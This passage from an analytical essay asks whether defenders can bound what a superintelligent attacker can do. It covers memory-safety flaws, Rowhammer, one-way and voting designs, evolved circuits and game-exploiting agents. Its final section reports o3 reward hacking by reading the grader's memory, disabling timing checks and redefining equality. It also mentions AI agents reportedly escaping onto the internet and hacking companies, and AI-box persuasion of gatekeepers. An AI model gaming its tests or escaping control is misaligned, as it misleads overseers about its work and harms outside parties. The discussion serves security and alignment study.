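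A second kind of error, *use after free*, occurs when a program releases a block of memory and later uses an old address to access it. By then the block may hold other data, perhaps put there by an attacker. Java and Go release a block only when the program can no longer reach it. Rust's compiler rejects any program in which an address could outlive the block it points to.

Kern shows how a compiler can remove checks that careful C programmers add by hand. In the example, a function adds two non-negative numbers to get an array index and rejects the sum if it is negative, which can happen when the sum is too large to fit and wraps around. The C standard doesn't define what happens in that case, so the compiler may assume it never occurs. Under that assumption the sum can't be negative, so the compiler deletes the check. With 2,147,483,647 and 2 as inputs, the compiled program reads memory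 about 8.6 billion bytes before the start of the array.

Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and ThreatDown gives 85 for 2022. According to Kern, their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it dropped below 20% in 2025. Much of the improvement came from no longer adding C and C++ code, since most of the old code was still there in 2024.

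The falling share of memory errors probably exaggerates the improvement, because other kinds of flaw seem to have become more common. If the counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, Android had about 70 other flaws in 2019. If there had still been 70 in 2024, when other flaws made up 76% of the total, there would have been only about 22 memory errors. The number of memory errors is better evidence, and it fell by more than three quarters, from 223 to under 50.

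Vander Stoep also compares the number of flaws per line. Android has about 5 million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for its C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million. One flaw is a tiny sample, but the top of a 95% Poisson interval is only 1.1 per million lines, still about 900 times lower. (People have had less time to search the Rust code, which favours it somewhat.)

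The single flaw was a buffer overflow in an image decoder, and Google fixed it before release. It was in a block of Rust code marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't check, such as controlling hardware directly. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The overflow wouldn't have been exploitable on most devices, because Android's default memory allocator puts inaccessible pages around large allocations, and the overflow would have run into one and crashed the program.

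### Hardware checks on memory

Because so much C code is already in use, chip designers have tried to catch its errors in hardware. CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, replaces each address with a *capability*, which also records the range of memory the program may reach through it. The processor checks every access against this range. A hidden bit shows whether a capability is genuine, and ordinary writes to memory clear that bit, so an attacker can't forge one by overflowing a buffer. CHERI needs new processors and recompiled programs. It also doesn't stop an overflow from one field of a record into the next unless the compiler sets narrower ranges.

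Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a different check, which the company introduced with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The system gives each small block of memory a secret tag and puts the same tag in the address the program uses to reach it. On every access, the processor compares the two tags and stops the program if they differ. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so an overflow fails at the boundary. When the system reuses a block, it changes the tag, so old addresses no longer work. Larger blocks have no tags, but the system keeps different types of data on separate pages.

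Memory tagging doesn't catch an overflow that stays inside one block, because the tag still matches. The tags also have to stay secret. Arm's design allows only 16 values, so an attacker who guesses has about a 1 in 16 chance of being right, and a wrong guess crashes the program. But an attacker can use speculative execution to find the tag without causing a crash, and researchers have defeated the memory tags on Google's Pixel phones this way. Apple says it designed its chips so that tags can't influence speculation. It also limited what an attacker can learn through the bounds-check version of Spectre, so that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code for a 95% chance of success.

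Apple's own hackers spent five years attacking the system. They tried to adapt real spyware attacks to it by substituting new bugs for the old ones, but none of the adapted attacks worked.

In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public attack on the macOS kernel that works despite this protection. It gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. Blazakis, Dang and Maine (2026), in *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge*, say they went from finding the bugs to a polished exploit in about five days. Both bugs were in code that connects to file servers. One made the kernel treat one type of record as another, because the kernel relied on a label in the server's reply instead of on what it had requested. The other returned memory that the kernel had never filled and that could still contain old data. Apple fixed both in macOS 26.6.

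Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find the bugs and write the exploit. Calif says the model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past such a new defence took human expertise. The exploit changes only data and never redirects the program's jumps, much like data-oriented programming.

Apple's protection therefore makes memory errors harder to exploit but doesn't close the class. Apple says the spyware attacks it worries about cost millions of dollars, and five days of work by a small team costs much less. But Calif's attacker already has an account on the Mac, a big advantage over someone trying to break into a phone from outside. Safe Rust would have ruled out both bugs, since it doesn't let a program reinterpret one type of record as another or read memory it hasn't filled. According to Apple, the protection needs an A19 or M5 processor or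 later, so it does nothing for older devices.

### Constant-time code

A memory-safe program can still leak a key through its running time. To prevent this, cryptographers write *constant-time code*, in which secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. They also avoid using secrets in instructions that take longer for some inputs than others, such as division on many chips.

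The square-and-multiply shortcut that Kocher attacked breaks the first rule because it skips a multiplication when a key bit is 0. A constant-time version always multiplies and then selects the right result by arithmetic. It computes b × m + (1 − b) × s, where b is the key bit, m is the result with the multiplication and s is the result without it. The processor goes through the same steps for either bit.

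These rules are enough only if a program's running time depends solely on its instructions and the memory addresses it uses. That was roughly true of simple processors, but later features have changed it. When a processor mispredicts what a program will do next, it can run instructions on a secret that the program would never have run on it. Hertzbleed showed that the data can change the clock speed. The compiler can also cause a leak by turning the arithmetic back into a branch, because the branch is faster and gives the same answer.

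The GoFetch attack is perhaps the most awkward case, because the prefetcher in Apple's chips can treat secret data as an address even when the program never does. The attacker chooses inputs so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about the key is right, then confirms the guess by detecting a change in the cache.

Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever the data. Arm's mode also turns off the prefetcher on Apple's M3 chip, but not on the M1 or M2. Constant-time code is still much safer than ordinary code, and it defeats Kocher's original attack. But programmers who write it depend on chip makers' promises about timing, and older chips came with few.

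### Software with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that keeps programs apart and leaves most other jobs to them. Its developers have a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification allows. As seL4's overview points out, this also rules out buffer overflows, since an overflow would make the kernel do something else. On some processors the proof extends to the compiled program, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

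NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation where seL4 began, presented a further proof for 8,830 lines of C. The proof shows that, under some strict conditions, one program can't learn another's data except through permitted channels. For example, devices such as network cards must not write directly to memory, because the kernel can't check those writes.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the gaps. The proofs take for granted the code that starts the machine, some handwritten low-level code and the management of caches. The secrecy proof covers leaks through data that the kernel stores but not through timing, and the developers say such proofs "can never be absolute". The proofs also assume that the hardware works, so a Rowhammer attack that flipped a bit in the kernel's memory would be outside them.

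seL4's developers are trying to extend its proof to cover leaks through timing, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. The kernel would clear caches and predictors whenever it switched between programs, and make each switch last a fixed time. It can do this only if the processor allows it. Tests found that x86 and Arm chips had no instruction for clearing some of this state, and in some cases no way to turn off the feature that held it.

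Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers, in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes their finding that the bugs were in the specifications, the tools, and the thin layer of unproved code that connects each system to the rest of the computer. After more than eight months of searching, Fonseca's team found none in the protocols that the proofs covered.

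Fonseca and colleagues had found many protocol bugs in unverified systems, so this looks like a success for the proofs. Jones (2017), replying to Faria on the same mailing list, objected that the fair comparison is with systems that had received as much effort of other kinds. That objection is reasonable when deciding how to spend a budget, but it matters less against a very capable attacker, because extra testing can't rule out an input that nobody tried.

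The MIT lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out that a specification can be too weak, as one for the password check would be if it left out timing.

Proofs also take a lot of work. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of C, or roughly half a working day per line. At that rate, proving the 200,000 or so lines of unsafe Rust in Android would take about 460 person-years, though different code could be much easier or harder to prove. Kern's approach keeps the risky code in a few small modules, so only those modules need a proof and the compiler can check the rest.

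AI could greatly reduce the work of proving programs correct, and language models can already write machine-checked proofs for short programs. A proof checker verifies each proof, so nobody has to trust the model or spend weeks confirming its work, as researchers did with Mythos Preview's AES attack. But the checker only confirms that a program meets its specification. If a model writes both the program and the specification, someone still has to read the specification and notice what is missing. Missing or wrong specifications caused some of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found.

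### The attacks that remain

Memory-safe languages depend on bounds checks, which the first version of Spectre bypasses, so a Rust program can still speculatively read outside an array. But the processor discards speculative writes, so the attacker can't use Spectre to overwrite a return address. An attacker who could once have taken control of the program can now only read from it, often slowly, though a stolen password or key can still lead to control. Rowhammer is an exception because it changes memory.

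Some of the remaining attacks are much harder to carry out than others. Gerste's attack needs over four gigabytes of input and fails against a simple size limit. The PostgreSQL flaw took little effort to exploit by comparison, because the affected programs used escaping. In programs that still paste input into commands, SQL injection is as easy as it was in 1998, and an attacker with a choice of targets will look for those programs first.

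Attackers can also exploit other kinds of mistakes. A memory-safe program with parameterised queries can still have missing authorisation, which means it carries out a request without checking that the person is allowed to make it. Missing authorisation rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking of software weaknesses, though the ranking is relative, so the rise doesn't show that attackers switched to it.

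The attack classes that engineers have closed most completely all involve an event that the language or interface can describe, such as a write outside an array or input that changes a command. Once the design makes that event impossible, even a superhuman attacker can't cause it unless one of the design's assumptions is false. If the description leaves something out, designers can add it and then limit it, as the seL4 developers are doing with time, but only after somebody has thought of it.

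## The reply that attack surfaces are physically bounded

Data and commands have to travel over something physical, such as a wire, a radio signal or a memory stick. An attacker needs a path into a system to change what it does, and a path out to steal anything from it. Proponents of this reply point out that designers choose how many of these paths to build, so they can block even attacks nobody has imagined. For example, an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other carries data in only one direction, so software at the receiving end, however sophisticated, cannot send anything back through it.

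*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the EA Forum, compares the physical limits on an attacker to chess, where even superhuman skill can't make up for a missing queen. That is almost certainly true against a perfect opponent, but against people it depends on how well they play. A version of the chess program Leela that trained to play without its queen beats strong amateurs in fast games, because they make enough mistakes to give the advantage back. Defenders can likewise make enough mistakes to lose the advantage that an attacker's physical limits give them.

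### A controller with almost no inputs

An engineer who had spent a career on hardware and software systems made the practical case in 2022, in a series of pseudonymous comments on the online forum LessWrong. The engineer's test for any system is what the attacker can control. If the answer is nothing, the attacker's intelligence doesn't matter. Ordinary computers do badly on this test because their owners want them to run any program and open any file. A satellite or a safety controller has no such need, so its designers can do the following:

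- They put the program in read-only memory, which the software itself can't change, and set up the processor so that it can't run code from anywhere else.
- They leave out browsers, user accounts and anything else that runs other people's programs.
- They install separate network hardware that drops unexpected messages and limits how often expected ones arrive.
- They give every valid message a fixed size and layout, and require cryptographic proof that the sender holds a secret key.
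- They have several computers do the same calculation and vote on the result.
- They keep the equipment in a guarded building.

The design is strong because its measures make up for each other's weaknesses. Fixed code alone does not stop an attacker from reusing code that is already there, which is how return-oriented programming got around W⊕X, a looser form of the same restriction. But the attacker still needs a memory error to start. Fixed-size messages make such errors much less likely, and the program is small enough that a proof like seL4's is feasible.

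### Limits from computation, information and physics

Vermeer and Heitzenrater make a more theoretical case in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, which summarises their 2025 report for RAND. They hypothesise that people can build reliable safeguards on limits that bind any intelligence. They want defences that make attacks take more time and energy and make detection more likely, but they don't claim that perfect defence is possible.

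In the main scenario, Alice sends Bob a message and an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan gains more and more abilities, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders respond by taking the keys offline, enclosing the equipment in metal that blocks radio waves, switching to encryption that should withstand quantum computers, and finally using a one-time pad.

Guessing an encryption key shows how firm a computational limit can be. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) includes Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information, in a list of limits on any superintelligence. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A computer that tried every 256-bit key and erased just one bit for each would use about 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, which is the sun's entire output for some 3 × 10²² years. (A quantum computer would need only about 2¹²⁸ steps,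 but one machine running a billion steps a second would still take about 10²² years.)

This limits guessing, but an attacker may find a better method. *From AGI to ASI* notes that limits from complexity theory often apply only to the worst case, and that approximate methods often do far better in practice. Mythos Preview made HAWK-256 far easier to break while staying within physical limits.

The security of a one-time pad doesn't depend on how hard a calculation is. Suppose Alice wants to send the digit 3, and she and Bob share a secret random digit, 9. She adds them to get 12 and sends only the last digit, 2. An eavesdropper who sees the 2 learns nothing about the message, because each of the ten possible messages would produce a 2 with exactly one of the ten equally likely secret digits. No amount of intelligence can recover the message from what Alice sends, as long as she and Bob use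 a fresh random digit for each digit of the message.

But the machine that adds the digits is a physical object. The wartime cipher machine that Bell's engineers spied on could be used with one-time tape, a paper version of the same method, and it still leaked the message.

The limits on manipulating the physical world are harder to state exactly. One comes from chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the uncertainty doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days. But an attacker who can see the results and make corrections doesn't need long forecasts, just as a driver doesn't need to calculate a whole journey in advance. Blocking data from leaving a system therefore prevents theft and also deprives the attacker of the feedback needed to make those corrections.

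In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to calculate how much intelligence can help someone who has to test ideas by experiment. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, imagines a pool of ideas of which a fraction r are useful. An agent of intelligence β picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of picking a useful one is β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the ideas are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19%, which makes the smarter agent 4.8 times faster. However rare useful ideas become, its advantage can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

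In Luuk's simulations of purely digital work, the smarter agent finished 8.6 times faster. Its advantage fell to 2.8 times when some steps required slow authorisation, which is a reasonable argument for putting such delays in front of dangerous actions. The simulations provide little evidence about unknown channels, because they assume that both agents choose from the same pool of ideas. The ceiling of nine follows from that assumption, and the model doesn't cover an attacker who thinks of ideas outside the other agent's pool. Luuk also accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure if it had enough knowledge and access, and that these bottlenecks are weaker when everything is digital.

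### How much a narrow path can carry

Suppose the defenders can't close every path out of a system but can keep the total leak to 1 bit per second. A terabyte, roughly the size of a large AI model, is 8 × 10¹² bits and would take about 250,000 years to leak at that rate. A 256-bit encryption key would take a little over four minutes.

Even a much slower leak can carry a key. In 2015 Mordechai Guri and colleagues sent up to 8 bits an hour between two neighbouring computers by heating one and reading the temperature sensors in the other. At that speed, a terabyte would take more than 100 million years to send, but a 256-bit key would take 32 hours. Every running computer gives off heat, so designers can't remove this path entirely and can only weaken it with distance or insulation.

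Limiting the rate of leakage therefore protects large secrets very well but small ones poorly, unless the small ones change. If a system replaces its 256-bit key every minute, an attacker who receives 1 bit per second learns at most 60 bits of any one key and still has 2¹⁹⁶ possibilities to try. This doesn't work for a secret that nobody can replace, such as the location of a submarine.

Inbound data rates are also a bad measure of danger, because a single bit is enough if it triggers a much larger effect. Luuk uses the phrase "disaster waiting to happen" for one version of this, in which a machine that can cause a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation check. The designers of such a system have to limit what a message can make it do, as well as how many messages get through.

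### Rowhammer as a test case

Rowhammer is a hard test for the reply because it broke a physical assumption that almost everyone had relied on, that a program can't change memory it isn't allowed to write to. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* explains the mechanism. Main memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory system refreshes every row at regular intervals, which are 32 milliseconds in the DDR5 chips that *PVAC* (2026) describes. Each access to a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and enough accesses between two refreshes can drain a neighbouring cell enough to flip its bit.

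A memory access takes about 50 nanoseconds, so a program can make about 640,000 accesses in 32 milliseconds. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues needed at least 139,000 accesses to flip a bit. By 2020 fewer than 10,000 were enough in some low-power memory of the kind used in phones, because smaller cells sit closer together and hold less charge. An attacker can target the tables where the operating system records what memory each program may use. If the right bit flips, the attacker's program can edit those tables and let itself read and change all of the computer's memory.

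The engineer on LessWrong thought people took this far too seriously, and argued that an attack works only if all of these conditions hold:

- The attacker knows exactly what hardware and software the target uses.
- They know which bit to flip and where it is in memory.
- The target runs their code.
- The code runs without interruption for minutes or days.
- Nothing repairs the damaged memory quickly enough.
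- No other computers check the result.
- The target doesn't crash first.

The engineer added that in the eight years since the discovery, researchers had reproduced the attack dozens of times, but nobody had reported its use against a real target.

Later research mostly supports the engineer's point about knowledge. Google agrees that an attacker needs a deep understanding of the particular memory system, and had special circuit boards built to study the defenses in DDR5 chips. But an attacker has to do this work only once for each type of chip. Anyone who can buy the same memory can do it at home and then attack many machines.

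The condition about time has become easier to meet. Most DDR5 chips are designed to detect rows under attack and refresh their neighbours early. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how these defences operate and found only a few gaps, spread over many refresh intervals. An attack has to stay in sync with thousands of refreshes to use these gaps, and existing techniques fell out of sync. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh and corrects its timing. It flipped bits in all 15 modules tested and took full control of an ordinary desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that all 15 modules came from SK Hynix and that the researchers used only one type of AMD processor.

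Error-correcting memory is a weaker defence than many people expected. It stores extra bits alongside the data, typically enough to repair one wrong bit in a group and detect two. Three wrong bits can pass unnoticed or trigger a false repair. The Phoenix researchers told The Hacker News (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025) that the error correction built into DDR5 chips doesn't stop Rowhammer. *ECC.fail* (2025) describes a successful attack on DDR4 servers with error-correcting memory. The attack altered a public key in a server's memory so that the server accepted messages the key's owner had never signed.

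Error correction also does little against RAMBleed, a 2019 attack that uses Rowhammer to read data from memory. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in the rows next to it, so an attacker can watch their own memory for flips and infer what is stored beside it. The attacker can detect even corrected flips, because each correction takes measurable time. RAMBleed extracted an encryption key from a login server at about 0.3 bits per second.

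The engineer's better argument was about small systems. A controller with 64 kilobytes of memory, writing at one gigabyte per second, can rewrite all of it about 15,000 times a second, which leaves Rowhammer almost no time to work. Many small controllers also use static memory, which isn't vulnerable to Rowhammer because it doesn't store bits as charge that leaks away.

As worded, the condition that the target must run the attacker's code was already false in 2022. The engineer discussed Nethammer, a 2018 attack that flips bits by sending network traffic, but dismissed it because the attacker can't choose which bits flip and needs about 500 megabits of traffic per second. But in Throwhammer, also from 2018, researchers took control of a server program purely by sending it packets. They relied on network cards, common in data centres, that let one machine read and write another's memory directly.

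Rowhammer requires a great many accesses to one row, and running code is the easiest way to cause them. This requirement still gives a useful bound. Ten thousand accesses in 32 milliseconds is more than 300,000 a second. If a controller accepts 100 messages a second and each causes one access to a given row, an attacker gets about three accesses between refreshes, thousands of times too few. The designers would have to check that no message makes the program loop over the same row, which they can do for a small program.

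Graphics cards are a milder counterexample. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* (2025) mentions work from the University of Toronto that followed more than a decade of attacks on processors' main memory. The Toronto researchers flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia card, and a single flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. They ran their own code on the card, and its error correction, which was off by default, would have repaired the flips. Still, the model kept giving answers, nearly all of them wrong, so waiting for a crash is not a reliable way to notice an attack.

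Memory makers have a more principled fix, which counts accesses to every row and raises an alarm when there are too many. Google says this is now an approved standard, but the DDR5 systems on sale when Phoenix came out didn't support it. An earlier DDR5 countermeasure, which gives chips extra time for repairs, arrived about seven years after the first Rowhammer paper and had no security proof, according to *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022). So physical attacks like these can be bounded, but memory buyers may wait a decade or more for the protection.

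### Three computers that vote

The engineer's condition about other computers deserves its own calculation, because redundancy can turn an unreliable defence into a very good one. Suppose three computers do the same job and the majority decides, and each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ in a given period. The faulty computers can win the vote only if at least two fail in the same period. If the failures are independent, the probability of that is

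3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸,

or three times in a hundred million. The true risk is lower still, because two faulty computers must also produce the same wrong answer.

Cosmic rays cause similar errors at random, but an attacker can keep trying. After a million attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 3%. But during those attempts, one computer would disagree with the other two about 300 times, so operators who watch for disagreements would have plenty of warning.

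Majority voting works well only if the computers fail independently. If 1% of failures affect all three computers together, the majority is wrong about once in a million periods, more than 30 times as often as if failures were independent. If all three run the same program and an attacker finds an input that breaks it, they fail together every time and voting doesn't help. Writing three different programs helps less than one would hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that students had written separately, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

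The engineer's argument applies unusually well to Rowhammer, since the weak memory cells are in different places in every chip, even among chips of the same model. It applies poorly to Spectre, because identical processors leak in identical ways and a vote among copies can't undo a leak. If the system must keep a secret, running three copies only gives the attacker more places to steal it from.

### Systems that have to read hostile input

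A controller can ignore almost everything sent to it, but a web browser or an email filter can't. Another LessWrong user raised this objection to the engineer, using the example of a system that watches the internet for AIs that have escaped human control. That system would have to read whatever those AIs sent, and its software would probably be large and complicated.

The engineer replied with a design that assumes some of its parts will be hacked. A cluster of computers reads the traffic. Each can raise an alarm only by filling in a fixed form, which a simple separate device sends to a central supervisor. A hacked computer can put false data in the form but can't send any other kind of message. Each computer also reports to the supervisor 100 times a second, so a crash doesn't go unnoticed. A human reviews every alarm before anyone acts on it.

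This shows how far a narrow connection can contain the damage from a rich one. The system can still fail at the job it was built to do, because a hacked computer can keep reporting that all is well instead of raising the alarm. As the engineer admitted, a detector that an AI can fool would fail in the same way without being hacked.

The other user then pointed out that the detector would need updates to keep up with new AIs. Updates open a path from the developers' own computers into the system, and code in read-only memory can't receive them. Defenders can slow updates down and require several people to approve them, but this leaves the detector out of date for longer. No design removes this conflict entirely, because the owner and the attacker both want to be able to change the system.

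### Paths missing from the list

The list of a system's inputs and outputs is a model, so the unknown-channels argument applies to it too. Before 2014, nobody's list included accesses to a neighbouring row of memory. Even a defence can add a channel. *RogueRFM* (2025) describes attacks on refresh management, a DDR5 countermeasure against Rowhammer that gives chips time for repairs. The memory has to pause for those repairs, and one program can trigger pauses that another can detect, which creates a covert channel between them.

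The best answer is to block paths by physical category instead of listing the ways to use them. A metal enclosure weakens radio signals whether or not anyone has thought of a way to encode data in them. An empty room around a computer weakens sound, heat and radio, and engineers can measure the signals that remain at the walls without knowing what they encode. This approach wouldn't have revealed Rowhammer, which happens inside a single memory module. It works for the boundary between a system and the outside world, but much less well for boundaries between programs that share a chip, where most of the surprises of the last twenty years, including Spectre, occurred.

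### People and suppliers as paths

Somebody has to write the program into the controller's read-only memory, and somebody else has to make the chip. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as side channels and argue that an AI can't count on persuading them. They recommend requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret among them. If an AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one person and needs to persuade three, its chance of success is one in a thousand, provided they decide independently. As with the voting computers, independence is the weak point, because a convincing fake emergency could persuade all three at once.

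Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments provide a little evidence about persuasion by itself. He played a superintelligence and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, although some gatekeepers held out. We can't estimate the odds against a superhuman persuader from a handful of games between humans, but the games do show that a single gatekeeper is a poor safeguard.

A commentary on the EA Forum objects that human attackers have already defeated the safeguards in the RAND report. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, got into a plant with no internet connection. The commentary adds that people can be tricked into opening a shielded room or handing over a key, and that an attacker may not need much bandwidth.

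These examples are weaker evidence that attack surfaces can't be physically bounded in theory than that they are hard to bound in practice. Stuxnet could spread on USB sticks, a path into the plant that its operators had allowed to exist. A plant that never accepted outside media or equipment would have been much harder to infect. But real plants need repairs and new software, and the people responsible for them get tired and make exceptions. AI companies have had similar trouble. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July.

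The commentary's objection about scale seems stronger. Protecting every power plant, weapons store, water supply and self-driving car would take vastly more work than protecting one controller, and most of the people who would have to do it don't believe it's necessary. According to the commentary, there probably wouldn't be enough time if AI improved quickly. It still describes the approach as hopeful, because hardened infrastructure would protect against anyone's AI, including one controlled by a criminal or a hostile government.

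### Where the reply holds

The reply is convincing for a controller with one narrow, authenticated input, a small fixed program, redundant hardware and no secret worth stealing. Its designers can calculate what each message can do, and even Rowhammer, a very surprising hardware attack, is almost useless against it. Ruthenis may still be right that nothing of any real complexity could withstand a superintelligent attacker, but many dangerous machines could be run by simpler controllers. The reply also works for large secrets behind slow connections, such as a terabyte of model weights on a computer whose only output is a short line of text.

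The reply fails for phones, browsers and cloud servers, which run strangers' code on shared chips. It also fails for AI agents that read email and use the internet, because a cautious designer would remove the same paths that make them useful. The number of paths an attacker could use to reach these systems is bounded in principle, but nobody knows what it is.

Most infrastructure is in between. A power station may have a simple controller on each valve and an ordinary office network through which engineers send it commands. An attacker who takes over the office network can send the controller valid messages, signed with the right key. The worst damage the attacker can do through the controller then depends on what valid messages can make it do. Its designers can keep that damage fairly small, for example with a mechanical stop that prevents the valve from opening too far whatever command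 the controller receives.

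## Trained agents and evolved circuits that exploit unmodelled behaviour

Yudkowsky illustrated cognitive uncontainability with an agent that turns its transistors into a radio, an example that came from a real experiment. In several such cases, an automated search has exploited behaviour that designers left out of their description of a system. Most of these searches were blind trial and error. If trial and error can find an omitted channel, a very intelligent attacker should presumably be able to as well.

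### A circuit with unconnected parts

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex tried to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used 100 logic cells on a chip that software can rewire. The circuit had no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so many people thought the task was impossible.

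A string of 1,800 bits determined how the cells were connected and what each one did. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It made most of the next generation by combining the better strings and changing a few bits at random. The 5,000 generations required about 250,000 tests, or about two weeks at five seconds each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task at all, but by about generation 4,100 the best one seemed to do it perfectly.

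To see which cells mattered, Thompson wrote a program that froze cells at a constant value and checked whether the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells were needed, and a few of those had no wired path to the output. Freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit, although no other cell received the value it calculated. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally design these chips as if cells interact only through their wires, but the search had no such restriction.

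The 1997 paper reports no test of the circuit on other chips, though retellings often say it failed on them. Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit worked across the 10-degree temperature range it had evolved in, but made brief errors at 23.5°C and 43°C.

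### The accidental radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz signal from ten transistors and no capacitors. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation gave the search nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded strong output, even if it was noise.

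Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some of the other circuits scored well too, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal whose frequency kept changing. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Other circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground, and some stopped oscillating when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

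The radio is a closer analogue of an attack than Thompson's circuit, which did its intended job by unexpected means. The radio failed at its intended job and scored well only because the test was too short to reveal the failure.

### Agents that exploited bugs in games

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight Atari games. In each round, their program made 798 random variations of a network, let each one play, and averaged the best 50 to get the next network. A run lasted ten hours on 400 processors. Even 1,000 rounds would mean 798,000 games.

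In Q*bert, a game about hopping between platforms, one trained agent finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The platforms started to blink and the score rose to nearly a million, but the second level never began. The researchers noticed this when they watched the agent play, and didn't know what caused it. The trick was unreliable, since 22 of 30 test games with slightly different openings ended with a low score. They report a bug of this kind in only one of the eight games.

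*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. They were trained by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders in turn learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies.

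After 380 million games, however, the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the shelter. The simulation let agents move themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first, although small teams often ran out of time. Baker and colleagues think the game probably contains no strategies beyond the six stages they saw, which fits the bounded-surface reply, since searching longer can't find a move that the environment doesn't allow.

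### Language models and flawed tests

Language models differ from these earlier searchers because they have a great deal of information about the systems they exploit. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gives several examples from OpenAI's o3 model in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip, o3 wrote one that searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled part of the timing measurement. In another example, o3 changed what "equal" meant so that any answer matched the correct one.

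METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on another set, where the model could often see the whole scoring program, though that set may also have been harder. On one task it eventually occurred in every run. METR looked for suspiciously high scores, had another model read the transcripts, and checked the flagged runs by hand. The score search and the transcript review each missed cases that the other caught. Counting only high scores would have missed the many attempts that failed.

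The Q*bert agent had no information about what the game's designers intended, but when METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling o3 to use the intended methods didn't help much. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that on one task, METR measured a reward hacking rate of 80% with the original instructions and 95% when o3 was asked to use methods the designer probably intended. With 20 runs for each version, that difference could easily be chance.

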